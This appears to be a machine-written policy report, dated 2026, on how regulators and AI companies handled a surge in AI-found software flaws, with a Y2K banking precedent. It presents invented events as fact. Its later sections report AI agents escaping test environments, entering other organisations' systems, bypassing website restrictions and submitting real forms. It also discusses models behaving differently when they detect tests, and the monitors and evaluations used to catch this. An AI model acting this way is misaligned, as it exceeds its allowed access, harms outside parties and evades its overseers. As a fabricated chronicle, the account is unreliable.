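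Postponing an inspection could do more harm than delaying a questionnaire, since only an inspector can check whether a bank really tested its recent updates. The ECB delayed the questionnaire until February 2027, but Buch set no limit on how many inspections the teams could postpone or for how long. The ECB could publish the number of postponed inspections without naming the banks.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

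The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, published a warning on the same day as the letter. It had raised its rating of the danger of a cyber attack spreading through the system from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) explains why banks might run short of skilled people. Banks test security updates before installing them, because a faulty update can cause an outage. Until now they have usually had time for this testing. Software makers often get 90 days to repair a newly found flaw before it becomes public, and human experts took days or weeks to build a working attack. The new models can build one in minutes or hours, and are likely to increase the number of flaws found.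 If too many critical updates arrive at once, a bank must either leave some flaws open for longer or test less and risk an outage.

Filling in forms takes up specialists' time and makes this choice harder, so the ESRB's reasoning supports postponing the questionnaire. It is a much weaker reason to postpone inspections of how banks test and install updates, because a bank under pressure to cut corners needs closer checking. The ESRB did not recommend a pause, and it told supervisors to give "appropriate priority" to their work in this area.

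The warning also suggests that the pressure on banks may outlast any temporary relief. The ESRB expects AI to strengthen banks' defences too, but only gradually over the next few years, and Buch called the change in the threat "a long-term shift". By February 2027 banks may have as many updates to install as they had in July 2026, and could make the same case for another extension. The ECB would then have to refuse, or collect the answers in a way that takes less of the specialists' time.

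### After the October deadline

The ECB was assessing the action plans by 9 November, when it reported to the Eurogroup, the euro-area finance ministers. In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), the ECB said it was looking for areas for improvement and would share feedback on good practices with the industry. As of early December it does not appear to have published any results, so it is too early to judge how well the comparison works as a substitute check.

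In a passage about credit quality, lending standards and private credit, however, the ECB told the ministers that it escalates its measures where necessary so that banks correct findings in time. This suggests that the July relief was an exception for a particular staff shortage rather than a general loosening of remediation deadlines. In the United States, by contrast, the FDIC planned to close older criticisms that did not meet its new standard.

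British authorities responded before the ECB did. On 15 May, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told companies to plan for the new models and reduce the risks. They wrote that the models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). Their statement resembles the part of the ECB's letter that makes demands, and it is unclear whether they also granted any relief. Even if they announced none, they could have granted it privately, as AFME had wanted the ECB to do with its leniency on downtime.

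The ECB's letter also leaves out the euro area's smaller banks, which answer to national supervisors such as BaFin in Germany and DNB in the Netherlands. Neither the October deadline nor the later questionnaire applies to them. The ESRB warned that institutions with fewer specialists could become the weakest link in the system, partly because some defence costs are the same whatever a bank's size. A small bank with a handful of security staff may therefore have more to gain from relief than the large banks that received it.

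## NIST's choice of which software flaws to analyse, April 2026

A small bank has too few security staff to study every flaw reported in the software it uses. Like most organisations, it relies on others to work out how serious each flaw is and which products it affects. The traditional free source of this analysis is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported flaw and published a rule for choosing among them.

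### What the analysts add

A newly reported flaw first receives an identifier and a short public record, known as a CVE (for "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures"). Software makers and other authorised organisations issue CVEs under a programme that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors. The NVD copies each record automatically within about an hour. NIST's analysts, who are contractors, then "enrich" it by scoring the flaw's severity, classifying its cause, collecting references and writing a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions (U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database*, 2026).

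The product list takes up most of the analysts' time and is the hardest part to replace. Scanning software can compare the list with the programs on a company's computers and show staff which machines need repair. Without a list, staff have to read the record and check by hand. CISA runs its own enrichment programme but stopped writing product lists in December 2024, which left NIST as the only government source. Severity scores are easier to find elsewhere. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE programme supplied scores with their submissions, and CISA scored flaws that arrived without one.

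### A backlog older than Mythos

NIST (2026) explained the change with three figures. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. And submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. (The 263% may be a slip. Public counts show about 18,300 records for 2020, which would make the 2025 total 263% of the 2020 total, an increase of 163%.)

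NIST's record output was not enough to stop the backlog growing. The 2025 total was 48,171 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), so the backlog grew by about 6,000 that year, to more than 27,000. If submissions had stayed a third higher throughout 2026, about 64,000 records would have arrived, and at its 2025 pace NIST would have left another 22,000 of them unanalysed. It had never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and even twelve months at that rate would not have kept up with new submissions, let alone cleared the backlog.

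Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight days before the new rule, and all of NIST's figures describe growth before that announcement. The backlog began when NIST's enrichment contract lapsed in February 2024. According to the Office of Inspector General, a larger company had bought the contractor in January 2021, making the contractor ineligible for the next contract. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement in place when the contract ran out, and enrichment almost stopped. CISA, which had paid about half of the database's costs the year before, also did not renew its funding. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

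The number of records was also rising for several reasons. The CVE programme had allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, according to the website Zero Day Clock. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, were filing large batches on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug". They were the third-largest source in 2025, according to *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* by the blogger Jericho (2026). AI had some part in this before Mythos. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said new tools based on language models had already added to his team's work on product names, Infosecurity Magazine reported. NIST's lawyers went further and complained that the inspector general had ignored how the contract lapse coincided with the spread of AI. But the backlog jumped in February 2024 because NIST had almost no one processing records.

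The April rule was therefore a response to years of growth and a badly managed contract, and NIST would probably have needed something like it even without Mythos. On 2 April, the inspector general had sent NIST a draft report recommending a plan for the backlog and less work on severity scores.

### How the rule sorts records

All submitted flaws still enter the database. NIST gives priority to a record if it meets at least one of three conditions:

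1. The flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. NIST aims to enrich these within one business day of their addition to the catalogue.
2. The flaw affects software used within the federal government.
3. The flaw affects "critical software" as defined under a 2021 executive order, a category that includes operating systems, web browsers and programs that control who may log in.

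NIST puts any other new record into a class called "Not Scheduled". The record stays in the public database with whatever its submitter supplied, but NIST does not plan to enrich it. NIST also moved every unenriched record published before 1 March 2026 into this class. NIST may later enrich some of these, using the same three conditions, "as resources allow". The backlog contained no flaws from CISA's catalogue, because NIST had always enriched those first.

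The rule also reduces the work on each record. NIST no longer routinely calculates a severity score when the submitter has provided one, though it may if the submitter's score clearly doesn't fit the public facts. When someone changes a record that NIST has already enriched, analysts review it again only if they know the change materially affects their analysis. Anyone can email NIST to ask for enrichment, a separate score or another review.

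NIST moved the old records into a new class without analysing them. In practice, it cancelled most of its overdue checks, with an option to revive some. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, tracked the database's published status counts for three weeks after the change and called them a "shell game". The rule has no end date. NIST described it as a way to stabilise the database while it developed automated systems, but gave no date for those systems. A spokesperson told The Record that the announcement was "not a final update" (*NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge*, 2026).

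NIST at least published its criteria, unlike the Fed and the OCC when they paused bank exams a month later. A company can look up a record's status to see whether to wait for NIST or do the analysis itself.

### Which flaws it can miss

NIST acknowledged that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE". The clearest gap is a dangerous but not yet exploited flaw in less prominent software. Suppose thousands of dentists use the same booking program, and a researcher reports a flaw that exposes their patients' files. If no federal agency runs the program and it is not critical software, NIST leaves the record unscheduled, however severe the flaw. If criminals exploit the flaw and CISA finds out, NIST moves the record to the front of the queue, but by then the criminals have already taken some patients' files.

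Attackers are also getting faster. The security company VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Some attacks come much sooner. Google's researchers saw a group of attackers exploiting a BeyondTrust flaw, which an AI research agent had found, within four days of its disclosure in February, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported. CISA's catalogue would have triggered priority for that flaw only after attacks began. But BeyondTrust sells remote-access tools, which count as critical software, so under the April rule NIST would probably have prioritised the flaw before any attack. Because the rule also covers federal and critical software, it depends far less on known exploitation than it first appears.

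Catalogues also differ on which flaws attackers have exploited. VulnCheck's catalogue had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, while Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months. Different definitions and dates probably explain much of the gap. Still, attackers can be exploiting a flaw that is absent from CISA's catalogue, the only one that triggers NIST's one-day target.

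The target is an improvement because NIST previously had no written standard for how quickly analysts should enrich exploited flaws. The Office of Inspector General chose one weekday as a reasonable limit and checked 226 such flaws from February 2024 to December 2025 against it. NIST had missed the limit for 34% of them. A one-day delay matters more now that CISA's directive of 10 June gives federal agencies as little as three days to repair the most dangerous flaws.

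That directive ranks flaws differently. CISA sets the repair deadline according to whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attack can be fully automated, and how much control an attacker would gain. The last two criteria can identify a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it, but somebody has to analyse the flaw to apply them, and NIST lacks the staff to do that for every record. Sorting by the name of the affected software takes much less work.

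NIST could instead have given priority to any flaw that its submitter scored as highly severe. This would cover the dentists' booking program, but it would also let bad submissions get priority. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from a single source. The invented flaws still reached the NVD, and one had the maximum severity score of 10.

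The fake records also weaken the case for relying on outside scores, though NIST's own scores may not be much of a safeguard. In the inspector general's test, pairs of specialists independently assessed 69 flaws and gave identical assessments for only eight, or 12%. The test was strict, since each assessment combines eight judgements, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and a single difference counted as disagreement. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and double-check every score so that users can compare flaws from different software makers. This is a fair defence of a common standard, but NIST gave the inspector general no evidence that submitters' scores were biased. Analysts' time is better spent on the many missing product lists.

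### Who does the missing work

When NIST leaves a record unenriched, its users have to analyse the flaw themselves, buy the information or do without it. If 1,000 organisations each spend half an hour finding out which versions of a program have a flaw, they spend 500 hours on a job that one analyst could have done once for everybody. NIST therefore saves little compared with what its users may lose, though for a program with five users it may save more than they lose.

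Large companies can pay for a commercial database, so the burden falls more heavily on small organisations that use specialised software and have nobody to study it. Foreign users are also at a disadvantage, because one of the three conditions depends on what software the US government uses. A European hospital, for example, might rely on a program that no US agency uses.

Several security executives welcomed the change. In SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026), Vincenzo Iozzo of SlashID called the policy "sensible" and said language models were close to being able to rank flaws for individual organisations. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd said no central body could do this triage at the present volume. Both work for companies that sell security services, so they have an interest in this view, but Ford's point about volume is consistent with NIST's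 own figures.

Asking NIST to analyse a record limits the harm when somebody knows that the record matters. The maker of the booking program, or a researcher who has studied the flaw, could email NIST and explain that thousands of dentists are exposed. A dentist is unlikely to do so, because the practice's scanning software needs the missing product list to flag the flaw. NIST promises to review requests but sets no deadline for an answer, and it schedules the work only when it has the resources. It could make the process more useful by publishing how many requests it receives and how many concern serious flaws, which would also give outsiders a rough measure of how often its rule skips records that matter.

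### Twice as many records by November

Disclosures of software flaws grew far more in 2026 than forecasters expected. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, raised its forecast for the year from 59,427 records to about 66,000 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). Greig reported that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, already twice the total for 2025.

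The evidence that AI caused this later growth is much stronger. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of it to AI-assisted searching. Mythos Preview's share is harder to establish. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 records by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, although Project Glasswing's partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Partners may have repaired some flaws without publishing a record, or published them without crediting Anthropic, so 442 is probably too low. Even so, most of the new records seem to come from the many other researchers and companies that now search code with AI.

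VulnCheck found that the share of these flaws known to have been exploited held steady at about 1.4%, which supports NIST's decision to be selective. But the total number of flaws has grown, so the number exploited has grown too. Google counted more exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than the 127 it counted in all of 2025.

The new volume also strains the April rule. At its 2025 pace of 42,000 records a year, NIST can enrich all its priority records only if those records make up 42% or less of 100,000 submissions. Dropping duplicate scores should raise that limit somewhat. But the federal government uses a great deal of software, and if half of all records qualify, a backlog will form among the flaws NIST considers most important. NIST would then have to tighten its conditions or write product lists faster.

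On 12 August NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernising the database with AI and automation, with replies due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST wrote that "static prioritization" was among the traditional methods becoming inadequate, a criticism that could apply to its own April rule. In September CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). Better records from submitters would help most with flaws that NIST has not scheduled for analysis, because NIST adds nothing to those records. As of early December NIST does not appear to have replaced the April rule or set a date for ending it.

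## AI evaluators and the EU AI Office in 2026

NIST also houses the main US government office for testing advanced AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose estimates of how fast AI cyber skills were growing had proved too low. Few banks or hospitals can measure the size of a capability shock themselves, so the work of CAISI and AISI matters well beyond the AI companies. Both institutes have their own scheduling problem, because a stronger model can arrive while they are still testing the last one.

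### What the British and American testers did

Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI used two kinds of test. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, a model must exploit a planted weakness to find hidden text. In a "cyber range", it must carry out a long series of attack steps on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the ranges. AISI could compare the model with earlier ones because it has run such tests since 2023.

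On 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic announced the model, AISI published results for a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that this version completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The model's name had not changed, so an evaluator that re-tested only when a company announced a new product would have missed the improvement.

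AISI does not seem to have said what other work it postponed to make room for these tests. The British government gave AISI's predecessor an initial £100 million in 2023, so AISI started with a good deal of money.

CAISI has much less. Its operating budget for fiscal 2026 is $10 million, the same as in the two previous years, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing time. The think tank IFP estimated that the work the government has assigned to CAISI would cost up to $84 million, including $13.7 million just to monitor the field and run evaluations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, put its needs at close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Both want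 a bigger CAISI, so their figures may be generous. But the White House's own science policy director also told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources. (Granted AI counts a further $45 million of NIST money as part of the same effort, which could make the gap smaller.)

It is unclear when CAISI tested Mythos Preview or what other work it put aside to do so. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Senator Ted Budd's office on 30 June, announced a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish its evaluations again. The centre has since published some work, and NIST, which now calls it CAISSI, lists items on two models from the Chinese company Z.ai and on a joint project with AISI. Z.ai released the weights of the newer model, GLM-5.3, so anyone can download and test it without the company's permission. This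 makes Chinese models easier to evaluate and less awkward to write about than an American company's unreleased model.

The centre may have done more in private, but it does not seem to have had much influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer attributes the export controls to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If that is right, more funding would improve the centre's measurements but would not ensure that anyone used them.

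### Testing by the calendar or at a threshold

An evaluator can re-test models at fixed intervals, as bank examiners do, or only when there are signs that a model has become much more capable. AI companies' safety frameworks combine the two methods. The frameworks commit the companies to testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards if they find any.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model's "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts more efficient methods, had grown fourfold, or when six months of other improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0, introduced in February 2026, relies more on a regular schedule. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to explain how its analysis changes if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers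 every frontier model it plans to release, as well as smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

Testing on a fixed schedule can miss a jump in capabilities that comes just after a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in February, so under the regular schedule alone the next one was due between May and August, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The rule about significantly more capable models exists for this situation.

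Google DeepMind tried to solve the problem with a safety margin. Its "early warning" tests were to raise an alarm if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next test. The size of the margin depends on the pace of progress. If a capability doubles every *D* months and tests are *T* months apart, it grows between tests by a factor of

2^(*T*/*D*)

AISI earlier estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. At that rate they grow about 1.7-fold in six months, so an evaluator testing twice a year would set its alarm threshold at a little under 60% of the dangerous level. In February, AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months. At that rate capabilities grow 2.4-fold between tests, and those just below the old threshold would reach the dangerous level in three and a half months. Mythos Preview was ahead of even that trend, and a margin based on steady growth gives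 little protection against such a jump.

A threshold avoids this problem only if somebody measures whether a model has crossed it. For example, OpenAI has a rule about unexpectedly large gains, but it cannot know that an update has brought such a gain until it has tested the update. Its framework uses cheap automated tests to decide which models need a slower investigation by experts. Effective compute is easier to track, but it measures general progress, so a training method that improved hacking far more than other skills might not produce a fourfold increase.

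Even a direct test can miss a capability. Suppose an evaluator will order a full investigation if a model completes a cyber range at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The evaluator would then record no successes, but an attacker could run the same model 50 times and would probably succeed. More attempts make this error less likely, but each one takes computing time, and staff must check the result.

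The result may also be ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 without determining whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. This was sensible, because waiting for certainty would have meant releasing the model with weaker protection. The case also shows how much depends on the evaluator's judgement, and under these frameworks the evaluator is usually the company that wants to release the model.

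Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once a model has completed both of AISI's ranges, AISI can still use them to measure how reliably later models succeed, but not how much further those models could go. AISI therefore has to build harder ranges while keeping some old ones for comparison. The ECB faces a similar trade-off between improving its questions and keeping the answers comparable.

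The most practical arrangement is probably to run a short automated test on every new version, and a full evaluation whenever that test shows a clear gain or six months have passed since the last one. The short test would catch an improved version like the one AISI examined in May, and the six-month limit would catch slow changes that the short test misses. An outside body could do this only if companies gave it each version promptly.

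### The AI Office's powers and questions

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Companies' duties under these rules began in August 2025, and the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties or giving misleading answers.

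The Act does not set a schedule of examinations for the office. The office may evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It therefore has few routine checks to postpone when AI capabilities jump. But it depends on others to notice problems, and it lacks the regular contact through which bank examiners learn what is normal at a bank.

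The first trigger was a set of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed themselves. In the summer, their AI agents got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office sent both companies requests for information in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that it asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

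By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to people familiar with the matter whom Bloomberg interviewed. OpenAI had disclosed its incident in July, about three months before the questions became public and at least five months before any investigation could open. Part of that delay was unavoidable, since the office had no enforcement powers until August. Still, AISI saw one model improve markedly in five weeks, so by the time the office reaches a decision, the models in question may be well behind the ones that companies are testing.

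The office may also lack authority over the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and in October lawyers questioned whether the Act covers incidents that occurred during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this view because it requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. That duty would mean little if it began only at release. But the duty applies to companies whose models are already on the market, and a court may read the exemption to cover a separate, unreleased model. If the companies win this argument, the office will have no authority over the period in which a new capability first appears.

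Staffing also limits the office. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. Only some of them work on enforcement, and the companies they oversee can reassign more people than that to a single problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April. The office's enforcement role is also expanding under a law that the EU adopted in the summer, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

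### The delay of the high-risk duties

The same law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed another part of the AI Act. "High-risk" systems are those the Act subjects to its strictest requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, because they can seriously affect people's safety or rights. The Omnibus moved the dates on which these requirements begin:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
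|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, for example medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Cooley, the law took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the first of the old deadlines. Companies had known the likely new deadlines for months, but those that had prepared on time for the August deadline gained nothing from the delay.

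This postponement had little to do with Mythos Preview, since the Commission proposed it in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced the model. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the aim was for companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect. The Act requires high-risk systems, for example, to be sufficiently accurate. A standard specifies how the maker of a hiring tool should measure accuracy and what records to keep. Without one, each company has to guess, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears.

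Late standards justify a different kind of relief than a capability shock does. After a shock, relief should free scarce specialists quickly and end when the urgent work is done. When standards are late, companies cannot tell whether their work is good enough, so relief should last until the standards are ready. The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once standards were available, and no later than the dates in the table. The Parliament and the member states fixed the dates instead. Companies can plan better with fixed dates, but the EU can no longer start the duties earlier if the standards arrive early, and it will face the same argument again if they are still missing in late 2027.

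Postponing the duties for high-risk systems also does little to relieve the AI Office specialists who deal with stronger models, because national authorities will police most of those systems. One postponed requirement covers cybersecurity, so makers of AI systems for critical infrastructure have 16 more months before the Act obliges them to resist attacks that had become easier by April 2026. The planners of 2025 could not have fully weighed this risk. Some of these makers will have similar duties under other laws, but the EU could have kept the cybersecurity requirement on its old date.

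The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, and the AI Office's enforcement powers were still due to begin in August, as ComplexDiscovery noted before the law took effect. The EU therefore kept the duties most relevant to the shock while postponing others. This was consistent with good triage, although the EU postponed those other duties because of the state of the standards.

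### Anthropic's tests without live internet

In October 2026 Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations because they had begun to cause harm. It reported that Claude, during tests and internal use, had submitted real forms on websites and worked around restrictions (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). Most cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around an obstacle instead of stopping (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

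Anthropic had already restricted outside testers by the end of August, when its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that external cyber evaluations had resumed under new conditions, with no internet access by default. The company had also built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Its staff searched the records of recent internal tests and found that models had exploited various faults in the environments' setup, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

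The case for the suspension is strong. A bank exam takes up engineers' time, but an AI model being tested can break into another company's systems. The people who run the affected websites never agreed to be part of a test, and Anthropic could not be sure that its models would stop when they reached a restriction.

But a test without live internet leaves out part of what it should measure. Engineers can build a copy of a booking website and see whether Claude ignores a notice that forbids automated visitors. However, they can only include obstacles they have thought of, while real websites have broken forms, unclear rules and pages that change during a task. Some of the behaviour that Anthropic reported in October was discovered because the models had been working on real sites. A model may also detect that the site is a copy. If it behaves more carefully when it detects a test, a good result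 is weaker evidence of how it will behave for a customer. A harmful result is also weaker evidence, since the model may take a reckless step because it has concluded that nothing around it is real.

The suspension applies to internal evaluations, but Anthropic's customers still use Claude on the live web. Unless test copies of websites are good enough to reveal them, some failures will appear first in a customer's work. Anthropic can monitor customers' use instead, but monitoring finds a problem only after the model has acted. A safer compromise would be to test on real websites with their owners' consent and have a human approve every form before the model submits it. These tests would restore the untidiness of real sites, but they wouldn't show what the model would do without human approval.

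Anthropic will keep the suspension in place until it can assure control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). It had set a similar condition for the staff it moved to security work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. For a hazardous test, a condition makes more sense than a date, because the danger does not end after a fixed period such as three months. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the condition, and does not seem to have published a measure of control that an outsider could check. It could ask AISI to confirm that the new safeguards work before it reconnects its tests, although Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own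 tests, Axios reported.

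## Bank examiners and the Year 2000 date problem

Anthropic could not say when its models would be safe on the live internet again, so it set a condition instead of a date. Bank supervisors in the late 1990s, by contrast, had a fixed deadline of 1 January 2000. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so from that day they could treat "00" as 1900. A program calculating interest on a loan from 1998 might then compute the loan's length as minus 98 years.

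The repair was simple in principle. Programmers could store all four digits of the year or use a shortcut, windowing, in which a program reads 50 to 99 as the 1900s and 00 to 49 as the 2000s. The hard part was finding every date in decades of old code, then checking that the repaired systems still worked with each other and with other banks' systems. In a joint statement that the FDIC circulated in 1997, the bank regulators mentioned a lack of skilled mainframe programmers and system experts.

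Supervisors were short of specialists too. They usually spread examinations over a year or more, but now they had to check every bank before the same day, early enough for the bank to repair whatever the examiners found. In March 1998, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, testimony by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the regulators had started late and might not all have enough technical staff. By September, GAO was warning that they had less than 16 months to oversee more than 22,000 financial institutions, service providers and software vendors.

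### The examination programme

The five federal regulators of banks, savings institutions and credit unions worked together through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which divided a bank's Year 2000 work into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation (testing) and implementation. Banks had to set priorities among their critical systems by the end of September 1997 and largely finish changing code and equipment by the end of 1998.

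The FFIEC considered testing the most critical phase, because poor tests could hide serious faults. The Federal Reserve's *Procedures to Manage the Risks Posed by Changes to Information Systems* (1998) cites two testing deadlines. Banks were to have substantially tested their own critical systems by 31 December 1998 and to have finished all critical testing by 30 June 1999, which left six months to fix any problems before 2000.

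Examiners visited banks to check whether they were meeting these dates. The Office of Thrift Supervision (1999), which regulated savings institutions, carried out more than 3,700 Year 2000 examinations between June 1997 and March 1999, at least three for each institution. Its computer specialists also led or assisted in 300 examinations of the institutions' service providers. The OCC planned to examine every national bank by mid-1998, starting with the least prepared, according to BankersOnline. This was sensible triage because it covered every bank and gave the least prepared the most time to act on the findings.

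The FDIC's *Year 2000 Workprogram Phase II* (1998) went further than earlier rounds, telling examiners to follow up on the early phases, judge how well auditors were checking the work, and consider indirect risks, such as a borrower whose computers might fail.

Examiners also rated each bank's progress. In October 1998 the regulators issued minimum standards, the OCC's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Year 2000 Standards for Safety and Soundness* (1998), which they could enforce at their discretion. The FDIC's *Year 2000 Contingency Planning* (1999) announced in June 1999 that any bank rated below "satisfactory" had to maintain key deposit and loan information, presumably so that someone else could work out what customers owned and owed if the bank's systems failed.

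Compliance Action's *Oops! Y2K Snafu* (1999) reports that in spring 1999 the FDIC's inspector general, its internal auditor, found that examiners were not assessing banks' readiness adequately. After reviewing 469 assessments, the auditors suggested clearer guidance so that examiners would rate banks consistently, and follow-up visits or calls to confirm that banks had finished testing, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC's Year 2000 Efforts* (2000). The FDIC also introduced independent reviews of its examiners' work. A supervisor that sends generalists to check an unfamiliar subject should probably plan for such reviews from the start.

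### The freeze on new rules

Supervisors gave banks relief mostly by holding back other demands on the programmers who were fixing the date problem. If a regulator had changed the rules for recording certain loans in autumn 1999, those programmers would have had to reopen systems they had already repaired and tested. Supervisors could not extend the main deadline, and they did not pause Year 2000 examinations, whereas the Fed paused many of its examinations during the 2020 pandemic.

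In August 1998, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, promised in its *Policy Statement on Regulatory Moratorium to Facilitate the Year 2000 Conversion* that no new SEC rule requiring major reprogramming would take effect between 1 June 1999 and 31 March 2000. The SEC could still work on rules during that time and make exceptions in an emergency. The relief was incomplete because stock exchanges and accounting standard-setters could still change their own rules.

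The SEC had never halted its rulemaking for this reason before, according to American Banker's *SEC Official Discusses Y2K-Related Measures*. The relief came with a requirement that firms be certified as ready by 31 August 1999, and after 15 October the SEC could shut down any that were not.

The Fed concentrated on limiting changes to its own computers, which exchanged payments and other data with banks, and it tightened the limits in steps. From April 1999 it postponed discretionary changes. From July, new systems needed a joint review involving the Fed's Year 2000 office. Between 1 October 1999 and 31 March 2000 it allowed only critical, approved changes, apart from routine maintenance and emergency repairs. From 19 December to 15 January, even routine maintenance needed prior approval. The Fed reasoned that later changes would leave less time for testing and monitoring. American Banker's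 *Fed Urges Year 2000 Regulatory Slowdown* reported that the Fed also urged Congress and the other bank regulators to limit changes that required reprogramming.

The Fed also planned for the backlog. It expected postponed projects to pile up and promised to rank them in the second half of 1999 so that work could start in April 2000. In early March it would consider ending the freeze ahead of schedule. A year before the freeze began, the public therefore knew its scope, its exceptions, its end date and the plan for catching up. None of these details is public for the Fed's 2026 pause of cyber exams.

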